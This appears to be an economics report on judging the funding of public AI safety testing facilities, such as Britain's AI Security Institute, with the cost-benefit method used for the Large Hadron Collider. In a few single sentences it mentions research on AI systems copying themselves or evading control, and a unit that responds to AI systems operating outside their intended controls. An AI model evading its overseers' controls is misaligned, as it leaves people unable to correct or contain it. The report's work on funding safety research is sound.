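# Social cost-benefit analysis of publicly funded AI safety research facilities

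## Cost-benefit analysis and the facilities it would be applied to

Social cost-benefit analysis is a method for judging whether a public project is worth its cost. An analyst lists all the project's benefits and costs to society, puts a money value on each, and compares the totals. Governments have used the method since the 1930s, at first for dams and later for roads, railways and many other projects. In the 2010s a group of economists applied it to the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the particle accelerator near Geneva, whose discoveries have no foreseeable practical use.

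Several governments now fund facilities that test advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems for dangerous abilities and research how to make such systems safe. These facilities receive much less than a collider costs, but the money is public and could be spent on other things, and it is far from obvious how much they should receive.

### Adding up costs and benefits

A company's accounts cover the money it receives and spends. A social cost-benefit analysis covers gains and losses to everyone, though in practice "everyone" usually means the residents of the country whose government is paying. In AI safety, this convention may leave out most of the value of a warning about a dangerous model, because the warning is worth about as much in other countries as in the one that funded the research.

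The usual measure of a gain is *willingness to pay*, the most a person would pay to have it. If a driver would pay up to €4 to cross a new bridge and the toll is €1, the crossing counts as €4 of benefit, because the toll only moves €1 from the driver to the bridge's owner. Rich people can pay more than poor people, so the measure is biased towards what the rich want. Some analysts correct for this by giving more weight to poorer people's gains, but many do not.

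Costs and benefits fall in different years, and analysts bring them to a common date by marking down future amounts at a yearly rate, the *social discount rate*. They usually give two reasons: people would sooner have a good thing now than later, and people in future will probably be richer, so that an extra euro will mean less to them. The result of the whole exercise is the *net present value* (NPV):

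NPV = (B₀ − C₀) + (B₁ − C₁)/(1 + r) + (B₂ − C₂)/(1 + r)² + … + (Bₙ − Cₙ)/(1 + r)ⁿ

Here B and C are the benefits and costs in each year, r is the discount rate, and n is the last year the project has any effect. Each B is the difference between the world with the project and the world without it. When the outcome is uncertain, B is an average weighted by probability, so a one-in-a-hundred chance of a gain worth €5 billion counts as €50 million. A project passes if its NPV is above zero.

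In an invented example, an AI safety facility costs €100 million a year, and one year's work, paid for today, leads to a single benefit worth €110 million. If the benefit comes after two years, then at a discount rate of 3%, the rate in the LHC study, its present value is 110/1.03², or about €103.7 million, and the NPV is €3.7 million. If it comes after five years, its present value is about €94.9 million and the NPV is −€5.1 million. At a rate of 1%, the five-year NPV is positive. Discounting has a much larger effect over long periods. At 3%, a benefit of €100 million a century from now is worth about €5 million today.

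### What prices leave out

Analysts can use market prices for many items in the calculation. When the price is wrong for the purpose or there is no price, they substitute a *shadow price*, an estimate of what the item is worth to society. For example, the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab in October 2026, which will use AI to detect biological threats. According to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), the state will spend £100 million on the lab, and the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic will support it with up to £200 million in "model credits", meaning free use of their systems. The credits need a shadow price because their social cost is the electricity and chip time that the lab's work uses, plus whatever else those chips would have done. In the public accounts the credits cost nothing. Their social cost could be far below their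 face value when chips stand idle and close to it when chips are scarce.

Salaries also need adjusting to reflect the cost to society. When an engineer leaves an AI company for a government institute at half the pay, the institute pays only the lower salary, but society gives up whatever the engineer would have produced at the company. Prices can also understate benefits. Free software, for example, may save thousands of programmers a week's work each.

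Benefits fall into two broad categories. *Use value* goes to people who use something the project provides, such as a student who trains there or a programmer who downloads its software. *Non-use value* goes to people who use none of it but are glad that it, or the knowledge it produces, exists. For example, many people who will never visit Antarctica would pay something to keep it as it is. Non-use value has no market price, so economists estimate it with surveys that ask people what they would pay, a method called *contingent valuation*.

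Protection is hard to classify as use or non-use value. If a testing centre finds a weakness in time to spare a hospital from a cyberattack, the hospital's patients benefit even if they don't know the centre exists. Economists normally class this as use value, like the flood protection that a marsh gives the town behind it. Someone who says in a survey that they would pay €10 a year for an AI safety facility may well be thinking of their own protection. If so, an analyst who adds the value of preventing attacks to the survey figure counts that protection twice.

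### Why firms may pay for too little shared testing

The standard reason to doubt that AI companies will pay for enough safety testing is that much of what testing produces is a *public good*, which economists define as something that many people can use at once without using it up, and that nobody can easily stop others from using. Street lighting is a familiar example. A published method for stopping a model from helping with a biological weapon is another, because a tenth company can adopt it without leaving less for the other nine, and nobody can charge for it after publication.

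Suppose that ten companies would each gain €2 million from a shared set of safety tests that costs €10 million to build (again, invented numbers). Together they would gain €20 million, so the tests are worth building, but a company that built them alone would lose €8 million. The ten could agree to pay €1 million each, but any one of them could drop out, keep its €1 million, and use the tests anyway. The efficient amount of a public good is the amount at which the cost of a little more equals the total that everyone together would be willing to pay for it. A company deciding for itself compares that cost with only its own gain, so it buys much less.

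Harm to strangers widens the gap between what safety research is worth to a developer and what it is worth to society. If a criminal uses a model to shut down a power grid, most of the losses fall on people who are neither customers nor shareholders of the developer. Unless the law makes the developer pay for those losses, self-interest gives the developer too little reason to look for the danger.

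If this argument is right, companies will do too little safety work, but they may still do some. Lawsuits and lost customers cost money, so developers test their own models, and some also contribute to shared work. OpenAI pledged £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, a fund run by the UK's AI Security Institute for research on making AI systems act as intended. Support from Microsoft and others brought the total to more than £27 million, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI's pledge is modest for a company of its size, though it is hard to say what a proper share would have been.

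Not everything a safety facility provides is a public good. When one team uses an hour of computing, other teams cannot use it, and a testing centre can sell places to firms. The public-good argument is strongest for published reports, open tools and general warnings. A confidential evaluation is a mixed case, because only the developer and a few officials can use it, and everyone else benefits only through what those people then do.

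### What a facility contains and what comes out of it

Here, "AI safety facility" means a publicly funded testbed or evaluation centre, including its staff, computing power, test suites and access to models. Staff make up much of such a facility. The AI Security Institute, for example, lists more than 100 technical staff from industry, universities and nonprofit laboratories, alongside policy and operations teams. Its research covers, among other things, the misuse of AI in cyberattacks, the strength of developers' safeguards on their models, the ability of AI systems to copy themselves or evade control, and their influence on people's opinions.

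The facilities' central activity is the *evaluation*, a structured test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. Suppose officials want to know whether a new model could break into a company's network. The developer first gives the facility's staff access to the unreleased model, under security arrangements that keep outsiders from stealing or copying it. The staff write a set of tasks with checkable results, ranging from easy to very hard, such as finding a flaw in a program, exploiting it, and moving from one machine to the next. They build a mock network on isolated computers so that a successful attack does no real harm. Then they give the model the tools a human attacker would have and run it many times, since the same model may fail on one attempt and succeed on the next. Software logs each step and scores the outcome. The staff read the logs, compare the scores with those of earlier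 models and human specialists, and report their findings to the developer and the government.

A government can buy or build computing power, test suites and isolated environments, but early access to models has come largely through cooperation with the developers, in both Britain and the United States. NIST, the American standards agency, describes the leading companies as taking part in its testing "on a voluntary basis". Doubling a facility's budget therefore does not by itself double its access, and the benefits will probably rise less than in proportion to spending.

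The outputs, like the inputs, are varied. The British institute publishes reports on trends in AI capabilities and gives away Inspect, a software package for running evaluations that outside researchers can use and extend. It also distributes more than £15 million in grants. People who train at such a facility take their skills elsewhere when they leave. Facilities also issue warnings, such as telling a developer privately that a safeguard has failed or briefing ministers that models have crossed some threshold. Economists have long experience valuing software and training, but warnings are harder to value because they are worth something only if somebody acts differently on hearing them.

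### The main public facilities in late 2026

The British institute (AISI) is the closest match to the facility just described. In October 2025, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology allocated it £66 million for the financial year 2025/26 and then £60 million a year until 2029/30, or £240 million over the last four years, enough "to maintain current operations" (DSIT, 2025). The weather service gets more than five times as much in 2026/27. A year later, HM Treasury announced an additional £120 million for AISI to test new systems and develop technical standards. If the money were spread evenly over three years, it would add £40 million a year and bring the institute's annual budget to about £100 million.

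The same Budget pays for several related bodies. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) reported £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which is to detect and respond to AI systems operating outside their intended controls, and £70 million for a centre that will look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure. These bodies would act on some of the dangers that AISI studies. This complicates any appraisal, because a warning from AISI will be worth more if a competent unit receives it, and an analyst must then decide how much of the benefit to attribute to each.

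AISI's budget also leaves out some of the resources it uses. The institute has priority access to shared national computing, the AI Research Resource and the exascale supercomputing programme, which it values at more than £1.5 billion. That figure covers whole machines that serve many kinds of science, and AISI's share of their time is presumably small. But giving AISI priority makes other users wait longer, and a social analysis has to count that delay as a cost of the facility even if AISI isn't billed for it.

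The American counterpart is smaller and much less settled. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Department of Commerce, and was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until 2026. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the center's new name and its tasks, which are to develop guidelines for the security of AI systems, help industry write voluntary standards, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. Its officials also analyse Chinese models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind* announced agreements under which the center tests models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before their release.

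For fiscal year 2026, Congress directed NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement, and "up to" $10 million of its AI money on the center, according to Federal Budget IQ. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of the House of Representatives supported more money, also puts the center's allocation at $10 million. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives the center's current level as $11.0 million and the plan for fiscal 2027 as $28.0 million. The plan is part of a budget request that would cut NIST's total funding from $1,847 million to $854 million. Congress had not yet settled the matter in mid-November, when the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) still had its bill in draft. In June, a House committee advanced a separate bill to write the center into law and authorize its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center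 measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that the center had no permanent director, that it had stopped publishing its research, and that the White House had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office (*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, ABC News, 2026). It also put the center's budget at about one-eighth of AISI's. For a cost-benefit analysis, the end of publication may matter more than the small budget. A finding kept inside the government can still inform an official's decision, but it is no longer a public good, and most of the companies and researchers who might have used it cannot benefit from it.

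The European Union's four testing and experimentation facilities let European companies try out products in realistic conditions. They cover smart cities, health care, farming and food, and manufacturing, and have sites in 16 member states. They take products at what the European Commission calls technology readiness levels 6 to 8, roughly from a working demonstration to a finished system. The Commission gives their budgets as €40 to €60 million each and over €220 million in total. They launched in June 2023 with 128 partners, and EU funds cover €110 million of the total over five years, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *EU invests €220 million to test AI solutions for healthcare, food, industry, and everyday life*. If the matching money runs over the same period, the four together cost about €44 million a year.

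A firm can use these facilities to find out whether its hospital robot works safely on a ward. Nobody would use them to test whether a general-purpose model could help make a pathogen. This makes them easier to appraise, because their customers are identifiable and an analyst can ask them how much the testing saved them or what fee they would have paid. The hypothetical facility at €100 million a year is much more like AISI, though it would cost somewhat more than AISI's planned £60 million.

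### Choosing a number

DSIT's official estimate is that each pound of British public research and development spending yields, on average, £8 of net benefits in the long run. Applying this average to AISI's £240 million would give £1.92 billion, but applying it to any other line in the department's budget would give the same return per pound. The average therefore cannot be used to determine whether AISI should receive £60 million a year, £100 million or nothing.

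Economists appraising the LHC faced a harder version of the problem, since no one can predict what use a new particle will have. They valued the future uses of its discoveries at zero and added an estimate of what the public would pay for the knowledge itself. Only some of a safety facility's work presents the same difficulty. When its staff test whether a model can break into a network, they know the question and the possible answers beforehand, and often which decision depends on the result, such as whether the developer should delay a release. When they look for new ways to make AI systems behave as intended, they may find a method nobody has yet imagined, or nothing. One budget pays for both kinds of work. The Chancellor of the Exchequer had to choose a figure in October 2026 and chose £120 million. It is unclear what reasoning could have shown that it should have been £12 million or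 £1.2 billion instead.

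## How the Large Hadron Collider was appraised

The Large Hadron Collider accelerates protons around a 27-kilometre underground ring and collides them so physicists can study the particles produced. It belongs to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. In 2012 its experiments detected the Higgs boson, a particle theorists predicted in 1964.

In *Forecasting the Socio-Economic Impact of the Large Hadron Collider*, Florio, Forte and Sirtori (2016) asked whether the machine was worth its cost even if its discoveries never prove useful. Few people had tried to answer such a question in monetary terms. When the OECD studied CERN's effect on society in 2014, it preferred a qualitative account because it expected criticism of any figures. Florio, Forte and Sirtori chose the LHC partly because it was a hard case, arguing that a method that could handle the world's largest experimental machine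 could also handle smaller and more practical facilities. They estimated that the LHC's benefits would exceed its costs by about €2.9 billion, with around a 90% chance of a positive difference.

### Existence value and quasi-option value

The model starts with the benefits to people who use the LHC, which make up its use value. Scientists publish papers based on its data, students and young researchers train on it, firms learn from supplying it or use its free software, and members of the public visit it or follow it in the news.

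Non-use value has two parts. *Existence value* is what people would pay just for the knowledge to exist. *Quasi-option value* stands for the practical uses that the discoveries may turn out to have, which nobody can predict today. The whole calculation is:

NPV = Σ [(SC + HC + TE + CU) − (K + LS + LO + O)] / (1 + r)ᵗ + EXV₀ + QOV₀

The first part is the usual discounted sum over the years. The benefits are those to scientists (SC) and those from training, or "human capital" (HC), technology (TE), and outreach and culture (CU). The costs are capital (K), scientists' pay (LS), other staff (LO) and operations (O). The formula then adds the existence value (EXV₀) and the quasi-option value (QOV₀) as single amounts at the base date.

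They then set QOV₀, the quasi-option value, at zero, mainly because nobody can attach probabilities to the uses of a new particle. Einstein's theories of relativity are now used in every GPS receiver, but an economist in 1916 could not have put a value on that, and knowing it now doesn't help anyone value the Higgs boson. The other reason was technical. Economists normally use quasi-option value for the benefit of delaying an irreversible decision until more is known, and the LHC was already running by the time of the study. Some economists would in any case leave the term out of the benefits and treat it as a separate question about information.

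Florio and colleagues count any future use of the LHC's findings as worth zero, assuming only that the true value is not negative. They call this their main conservative assumption and suspect that it makes the total too low, but they prefer it to guessing. They were similarly cautious in forecasting the number of papers that would cite the LHC's work. They allowed for no further jump like the one that followed the Higgs discovery, in effect assuming that the collider would find nothing else of importance before 2025.

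### Costs and the simulation

The costs cover building, upgrading and running the collider and its four main experiments from 1993 to 2025. CERN's accounts don't always separate spending on the LHC from spending on the laboratory's other work, so the authors estimated the LHC's shares with help from CERN staff. For example, they assigned the LHC all the spending on the collider itself, but only half the spending on an older group of accelerators that also serves other experiments. They report that the result stays positive even if the LHC's share of general overheads rises to 75%.

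All amounts are in 2013 euros, with a 3% discount rate applied to earlier and later years, so a cost of €100 in 1993 counts as about €181 and a cost of €100 in 2025 counts as about €70. The total cost is €13.5 billion. It excludes interest on loans, which only moves money from one party to another, and the costs of accidents and of dismantling the machine, for lack of reliable figures. It also excludes scientists' pay, for a reason discussed below.

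Most of this money had already been spent when the study began. The expected cost for 2014 to 2025 was only €1.97 billion, so most of the uncertainty is about the benefits.

To estimate how much that uncertainty could change the result, the authors ran a Monte Carlo simulation. They picked 19 uncertain quantities and gave each a range of possible values, usually by choosing a minimum, a maximum and a most likely value. A computer then drew one value for each quantity at random, calculated the net present value, and repeated this 10,000 times. The average of the results is the expected net present value, and the share below zero is the estimated chance of a loss. That estimate depends on the ranges the authors chose. It also assumes that the model's structure is correct, so it doesn't account for the possibility that a whole category of benefit is wrongly conceived.

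### Estimating the benefits

| | Present value (€ billion) | As a share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Publications | 0.28 | 2% |
| Training | 5.5 | 41% |
| Technology | 5.3 | 39% |
| Outreach | 2.1 | 16% |
| Existence value | 3.2 | 24% |
| Total benefits | 16.4 | 121% |
| Cost | 13.5 | |
| Net present value | 2.9 | |

Publications are the smallest benefit, although they are the closest to the LHC's purpose. The appraisal counted outside scientists' papers that cite the LHC's papers, and valued them at what those scientists are paid for the time they spend writing. It added the value of the time scientists spend downloading and citing the work. This method measures how much the LHC's papers matter to other scientists' work, and leaves aside their findings about nature.

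Training is the largest benefit. The appraisal estimated that about 36,800 students and postdoctoral researchers would pass through the LHC between 1993 and 2025, and that each would earn more over a 40-year career as a result. In a survey, former students who had found jobs put this gain at 9.3% of salary on average. The appraisal added 2.5 percentage points because some trainees leave academic research for better-paid work in industry and elsewhere, and applied the total of 11.8% to typical American salaries. After discounting, the benefit is €5.5 billion, or about €150,000 per trainee.

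The smaller of the technology benefit's two parts is the profit that CERN's suppliers make from other customers. A firm that builds an unusual magnet for CERN may learn things that help it sell magnets elsewhere. With help from CERN staff, the study graded a sample of 300 orders on a five-point scale, from ordinary goods to cutting-edge equipment, and concluded that about 35% of CERN's purchasing was high-tech. It used an estimate from earlier surveys of CERN's suppliers that each euro of high-tech orders leads to three euros of extra sales to other customers over five years. Profit margins in similar firms averaged 13.1%, so a €100 high-tech order produces €300 of new sales and about €39 of benefit. Profit on the CERN order itself doesn't count because it is already part of the LHC's cost.

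The margins are earnings before depreciation, so the calculation ignores wear on the machines a supplier needs for the extra sales. A statistical study reported in Florio (2019), *Social Cost-Benefit Analysis of Research Infrastructures*, gives some later support for the general idea. It linked CERN orders to more research spending by high-tech suppliers, and through this to more patents, higher productivity and higher revenue, but found no significant effect for other suppliers.

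About 62% of the technology benefit comes from two free programs written for particle physics. ROOT analyses large datasets, and about 25,000 people outside physics used it in 2013, many of them in finance. GEANT4 simulates the passage of particles through matter, which is useful in medicine and space research. The appraisal valued ROOT at what its users would have paid for a commercial product, about €1,500 a year each, and GEANT4 at what other organisations would have spent to develop something similar.

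For outreach, the appraisal mostly valued people's time and travel. If a family spends €700 to visit CERN, the visit is presumably worth at least that much to them. The same reasoning applies to the time people spend reading or watching news about the LHC. The appraisal counted the news audience at its two peaks, the first run in 2008 and the Higgs announcement in 2012, and assumed that each person spent two minutes on the news. At the central values of half a billion people and €17 an hour, the benefit is about €280 million. That is a large sum to base on two minutes of attention per person, and the appraisal's own range for the audience runs from zero to a billion people.

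Later work shows how much the outreach figure depends on what an analyst includes. Florio cites a 2018 study of CERN's cultural effects that put a monetary value on the time people spend watching CERN videos. YouTube accounted for about CHF 1.9 billion of the CHF 2.4 billion total. In the LHC appraisal, most of the outreach benefit had come from visitors.

The existence value of €3.2 billion rests on a survey that asked 1,027 university students in four countries what they would pay each year for the LHC's research. The appraisal multiplied the yearly amount by 30 years without discounting, because it treated existence value as a single amount at one moment. But the survey asked about yearly payments, which analysts would normally discount. Discounting 30 equal payments at 3% would reduce the existence value to about €2.1 billion and the project's net present value to €1.8 billion.

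### The result with and without existence value

In the simulation, the chance of a loss was below 9%. The ratio of benefits to costs was about 1.2. The internal rate of return, the discount rate at which the net present value is zero, was 4.7%.

Florio and colleagues do not report a total without existence value, but it can be calculated from their averages. Subtracting the €3.2 billion of existence value from total benefits of €16.4 billion leaves €13.2 billion, about €0.3 billion less than the costs of €13.5 billion. If the simulated results follow a roughly bell-shaped curve, excluding existence value lowers the chance that benefits exceed costs from about 91% to slightly under one half.

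The outcome depends on training and technology as well as existence value. Without training, the LHC's costs would exceed its benefits by €2.6 billion, and without technology by €2.4 billion. But existence value is the only item that gives any weight to the knowledge itself. The others would be much the same for a different machine of similar cost that trained as many people, bought equally difficult equipment and drew as many visitors. If a reader distrusts surveys about what people would pay and leaves existence value out, the project roughly breaks even on the benefits of training, purchases from high-tech firms, software and tourism. That is still a better result than many people would expect from pure science when its discoveries are given no value.

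The margin is also thin compared with another cost that the authors left out. Taxes discourage some work and investment, so many economists hold that a euro of public money costs society more than a euro. The authors didn't correct for this because they followed European Commission guidance, which doesn't recommend a correction for projects funded by international grants. They said that the net present value would stay positive for the usual range of corrections. On their average estimates, it would stay positive if the correction were below about 21% of the cost.

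### Scientists' pay

The appraisal leaves out both the pay of the LHC's scientists and the value of the papers they write, on the assumption that the two are equal. The authors had no market price for a physics paper, because libraries pay for journals and most papers in the field are free online. In such cases the European Commission's guide allows analysts to value a product at its cost of production. They added that estimating the pay and the papers separately would have been an "overwhelming task", with around 10,000 scientists taking part at any time.

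An item valued at its own cost can never lower a project's net present value. If CERN's partners had hired twice as many physicists to write papers that nobody read, the net present value would have been the same. The physicists' salaries also help pay for the training and knowledge that the appraisal counts elsewhere as benefits, so it leaves out part of the cost of those benefits.

The size of the missing cost is hard to determine. Bastianin, Del Bo and colleagues (2022) appraised an upgrade of the LHC in *Projecting the socio-economic impact of a Big Science Center*. They put the average production cost of an LHC paper at CHF 12,876 and the number of such papers between 1993 and 2025 at 22,886. The total cost is therefore about CHF 295 million, or less than CHF 30,000 for each of the 10,000 scientists over the whole period, which is less than one year's pay. The unit cost may cover only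 part of the authors' time. If it covers all of their time, the papers are worth far less than the salaries, and a gap of €2.9 billion between the two would be enough to eliminate the LHC's net present value.

### The salary premium

The estimate of the training benefit depends on what 384 current and former LHC students and researchers said about their own pay. A better test would compare the earnings of people who trained at the LHC with those of similar people who trained elsewhere. Florio and colleagues agree this would have been ideal, but most of the trainees had arrived after 2008 and had not worked long enough. Instead, they relied on the finding that current students expected about the same pay premium as former students reported, which suggested to them that people in this small field know the job market well.

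Both groups may also agree because they share the same flattering belief. And a real difference in pay might not be caused by the LHC, since CERN attracts able people who would probably have earned more than average anyway. Even if CERN's name raises someone's pay, society may gain less than that person does. When an employer chooses a CERN researcher over an equally good candidate because of the name on the CV, the other candidate loses what the researcher gains.

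Florio describes a later check in which researchers asked 332 leaders of research teams at CERN whether a premium of 5% to 12% was plausible, and 85% agreed that it was. The team leaders know both students who went to CERN and students who did not, so their answers are useful evidence. However, they were responding to a range the researchers had given them, and they have some interest in believing that their students do well. Florio still listed control groups as a task for further research.

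If everything else stays the same, the LHC breaks even at a premium of about 5.6%, which falls inside the team leaders' range. The simulation barely tests whether the premium could be that low. The stated uncertainty in the premium is a range of 2 to 3 percentage points for the move to better-paid sectors, and Bastianin and colleagues, who use the same total of 11.8%, vary it only from 11.3% to 12.3%. The reported chance of a loss therefore leaves out one of the most likely causes of a loss, a premium below 5.6%.

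### Free software

The appraisal valued the free software by assuming that users would otherwise have bought or built a replacement. It acknowledged that some ROOT users could have switched to R, a free statistics program, while the most expensive commercial licence it found cost €17,000 a year. It used a range of €1,000 to €2,000, which is low compared with the highest price but still assumes that a typical user would have paid something.

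Florio later reported a different way of valuing ROOT. Researchers asked about 200 users how much time the program saved them compared with the alternatives, and valued that time at the users' salaries. Their estimate was €1.7 to €2.1 billion, compared with €714 million in the LHC appraisal. This supports the view that the appraisal's figure was cautious, although Florio called the total number of users a "guess".

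GEANT4 is a bigger problem. The appraisal puts the savings from it at about €2.8 billion in total up to 2025, which is most of the software benefit. The program had cost about €35 million to develop by 2013, so the estimated savings are 80 times its development cost. For 38 centres that had helped to write it, the appraisal reduced the savings by counting only the value of each centre's own contribution. For other users it counted the full development cost. A hospital or space agency seems unlikely to spend €35 million on its own version, since several could share the cost of one, or some could do without. The estimated savings from GEANT4 are almost as large as the net present value of the entire LHC, and the later work on ROOT does not confirm them.

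### The high-luminosity upgrade

CERN is now upgrading the LHC to produce many more collisions. In their appraisal of this upgrade, Bastianin and colleagues kept the same categories of benefit and the 3% discount rate, but they added an explicit comparison with a scenario in which the LHC runs without the upgrade until about 2031 and then stops, with only basic maintenance afterwards. Their forecast ends in 2038, but CERN (2025) has since given 2041 as the end of operations.

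The comparison separates the upgrade from the money CERN had already spent. The whole programme since 1993 has a benefit-cost ratio of 1.15. The upgrade alone adds CHF 5.2 billion of benefits for CHF 2.9 billion of cost, a ratio of 1.76. Its ratio is higher largely because the tunnel and most of the machine already exist, so a fairly small extra cost keeps the training and purchasing going for years longer. The upgrade's benefits would still be well above its cost without existence value, which contributes only CHF 0.55 billion of them.

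The training figure again depends on what the trainees would otherwise do. The authors expect 40,567 young researchers to take part with the upgrade and 20,770 without it. They say that without the upgrade, the rest would work on other programmes at CERN or at laboratories elsewhere, where they would presumably learn something too. The calculation appears to include no salary premium for this, and if so it overstates the gain from the upgrade.

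A larger simulation, with 15 uncertain parameters and 50,000 draws, found a 94% chance that benefits exceed costs. This result applies to the whole programme since 1993, because governments had already agreed to pay for the upgrade, so it doesn't show how likely the upgrade itself was to be a good decision. In a separate test with total costs fixed at 11% (about CHF 2.5 billion) above the expected level, the chance that benefits exceed costs fell to 80%. That is a severe test compared with the upgrade's own extra cost.

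One range in the simulation is surprisingly wide. To allow for new software from the upgrade, the simulation multiplies the value of ROOT by a factor whose most likely value is 2 but whose maximum is printed as 45, which gives an average of 16. If the printed range is correct, the simulated benefits are on average much larger than those in the main estimate, and the 94% depends partly on software that has not been written yet.

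### The Future Circular Collider

CERN would like to follow the LHC with the Future Circular Collider (FCC), in a new tunnel about 91 kilometres long. Its first stage would collide electrons with positrons. Gutleber, Alix and colleagues (2024), in *Results of the socio-economic impact study*, gave interim figures of CHF 35.1 billion in benefits and CHF 21.2 billion in costs, discounted at 2% instead of 3%. The benefit-cost ratio was 1.66 (range 1.44 to 1.87). The largest benefit was data and software, at CHF 10.4 billion. New entries included renewable energy, the reuse of waste heat, and CHF 3.4 billion for assets that would still be useful at the end. The figures did not yet include costs such as carbon emissions and the loss of farmland and forest.

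The final figures were much lower. In *Future Circular Collider Feasibility Study Report*, Benedikt, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) put the benefits at about CHF 24 billion over 40 years and the net present value at about CHF 4 billion, a ratio of about 1.2. They included environmental costs and described their assumptions as the most conservative. The estimated benefits had fallen by about CHF 11 billion in nine months, before construction had begun, so analysts evidently have a lot of freedom in deciding what to count.

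The most important change in method is the treatment of non-use value. The FCC's appraisers still asked members of the public what they would pay, but used the answer as a separate test instead of including it in the total. If people would pay more than their country's contribution, the spending is consistent with what the public wants. If they would pay less, Benedikt and colleagues say the project should be revised. This avoids adding hypothetical payments to actual costs and savings, and it means the FCC's ratio of 1.2, unlike the LHC's, doesn't depend on a survey.

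| | Benefits | Costs | Benefit-cost ratio | Ratio without non-use value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LHC (2016) | €16.4bn | €13.5bn | 1.2 | 0.98 |
| LHC with upgrade (2022) | CHF 25.6bn | CHF 22.3bn | 1.15 | 1.01 |
| Upgrade alone (2022) | CHF 5.2bn | CHF 2.9bn | 1.76 | 1.57 |
| FCC, interim (2024) | CHF 35.1bn | CHF 21.2bn | 1.66 | 1.66 |
| FCC, final (2025) | CHF 24bn | CHF 20bn | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The first three ratios in the last column come from subtracting existence value from the published totals, and the appraisers did not report them.

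CERN has a stake in these results. *Socio-economic impacts of the lepton collider-based research infrastructure* (2025), the study behind the FCC figures, lists CERN among its authors' institutions, along with the University of Milan, the French research agency CNRS, and CSIL, the Milan research centre where Sirtori worked on the LHC appraisal. CERN's brochure for the project, *Impact Future Circular Collider* (2026), cites the positive net present value as evidence that the collider is "a sustainable investment". This doesn't make the figures wrong, but the people who know enough to estimate the benefits often want the collider built.

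Some of the same people have warned about the method's limits. *Sustainability Assessment of Future Accelerators* (Bloise, Cennini and colleagues, 2025), which Gutleber co-wrote for a working group set up by the heads of the large particle physics laboratories, recommends a full cost-benefit analysis for every future accelerator. But it also says that such an analysis does not capture the value of the science, and that funders must not use the results to compare or choose between research projects. In their view, science projects can typically achieve a positive net present value. If so, a positive result can reassure a government that a collider is not a waste of money, but it gives little help in deciding whether to build it or spend the same sum on something else.

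## The case for applying the collider method to AI safety facilities

An AI safety facility is in several ways easier to appraise than a collider. Florio and colleagues argued that applying the method successfully to the LHC "guarantees" success with simpler facilities, because the LHC is so large, has such complicated ownership and runs for more than thirty years. A national testing centre usually has one owner and one main funder. The British institute's budget is a single line in a departmental table, so its costs need much less apportioning than CERN's.

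One case cannot guarantee much about others, but in 2015 Pancotti and colleagues applied the same method to a second facility, CNAO, an Italian accelerator used to treat cancer.

The method appeals for AI safety mainly because it produces a figure without estimating what a facility will discover or which disasters it will prevent. To value a safety facility by what it prevents, an analyst has to estimate how likely a catastrophe is and how far the facility lowers the chance, and well-informed people disagree widely about both. The collider method includes benefits to trainees and software users, who can be counted. These benefits arrive whether or not the facility ever finds a dangerous model, so people who think the risks of AI are exaggerated could accept the same total as people who are deeply worried about them. The total is therefore a lower bound on the facility's value. If it covered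 the budget, a government could fund the facility without first settling the argument about AI risk. If it fell short, the facility's other benefits would have to be worth at least the difference to justify the funding.

This is a modest use of the method. Its inventors, Florio and colleagues, did not want funding decisions to depend only on measurable benefits. British officials seem to agree, since the National Audit Office's *DSIT’s investment in research infrastructure* (2026) found that they do not rely primarily on benefit-cost ratios when they compare projects. A floor could still be useful to them if its figures are sound.

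A hypothetical facility that spends €100 million a year illustrates what the floor might look like. Its figures are invented, except those from the LHC appraisal. The calculation compares one year's spending with the present value of the benefits from that year's work, and leaves out whatever non-users would pay.

### Trainees

Suppose that 100 people finish their training at the facility each year. Each then earns 11.8% more than they otherwise would, the premium in the LHC appraisal, on a salary of €100,000 for 40 years. The gain is €11,800 a year per person, and at a 3% discount rate the whole cohort's gain is worth:

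100 × €11,800 × (1 − 1.03⁻⁴⁰)/0.03 ≈ €27.3 million

That is about €273,000 per trainee, compared with €150,000 at the LHC. The difference comes mainly from the higher salary, which is plausible for AI specialists.

The number of trainees is harder to defend. The LHC appraisal counted doctoral and technical students, research fellows and visiting researchers up to the age of 35, but not people on summer schools or short courses. AISI, by contrast, recruits many of its staff from AI companies and established research groups, and it would be hard to count someone who has already led a team at OpenAI as a trainee. If each trainee stayed for two years, the illustrative facility would have 200 at any time, probably more than all its other researchers combined.

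The facility could reach 100 trainees a year by paying for students elsewhere. *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025) proposes a similar American fellowship. Doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers would receive funding, computing power and placements in government laboratories, while other recruits would spend fixed terms managing small, fast grants. The programme would cost about $40 million a year, including the grants, or $5 to $10 million as a pilot. The full programme would take up a large part of a €100 million budget, so that number of trainees is a generous assumption for a facility that also has to test models.

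The LHC did much better on this count, training about 270 people for every €100 million of cost, excluding scientists' pay. Several hundred universities and laboratories take part in its experiments and can send their own students. A centre that handles unreleased models under tight security would find it difficult to admit outside students in the same way.

It is also doubtful that the LHC's salary premium applies to AI safety facilities. About 2.5 of its 11.8 percentage points come from moves into better-paid work. Of the former students surveyed, 14% had gone to industry or other sectors, where pay was 13% to 18% higher. This part of the premium could be far larger in AI. If 30% of trainees took jobs paying 50% more, it alone would be 15 percentage points.

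But pay is a flawed measure of this training's success. A trainee who turns down an AI company to work for a public testing institute at a lower salary reduces the measured benefit, even though a government would presumably welcome the choice. The pay premium for physicists has the same flaw in principle, but it matters more here because much of the work the facility trains people for is a public good, which employers have too little reason to pay for. The assumption that the premium lasts 40 years is also more doubtful here, since AI skills may go out of date much faster than physics skills.

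### Free software

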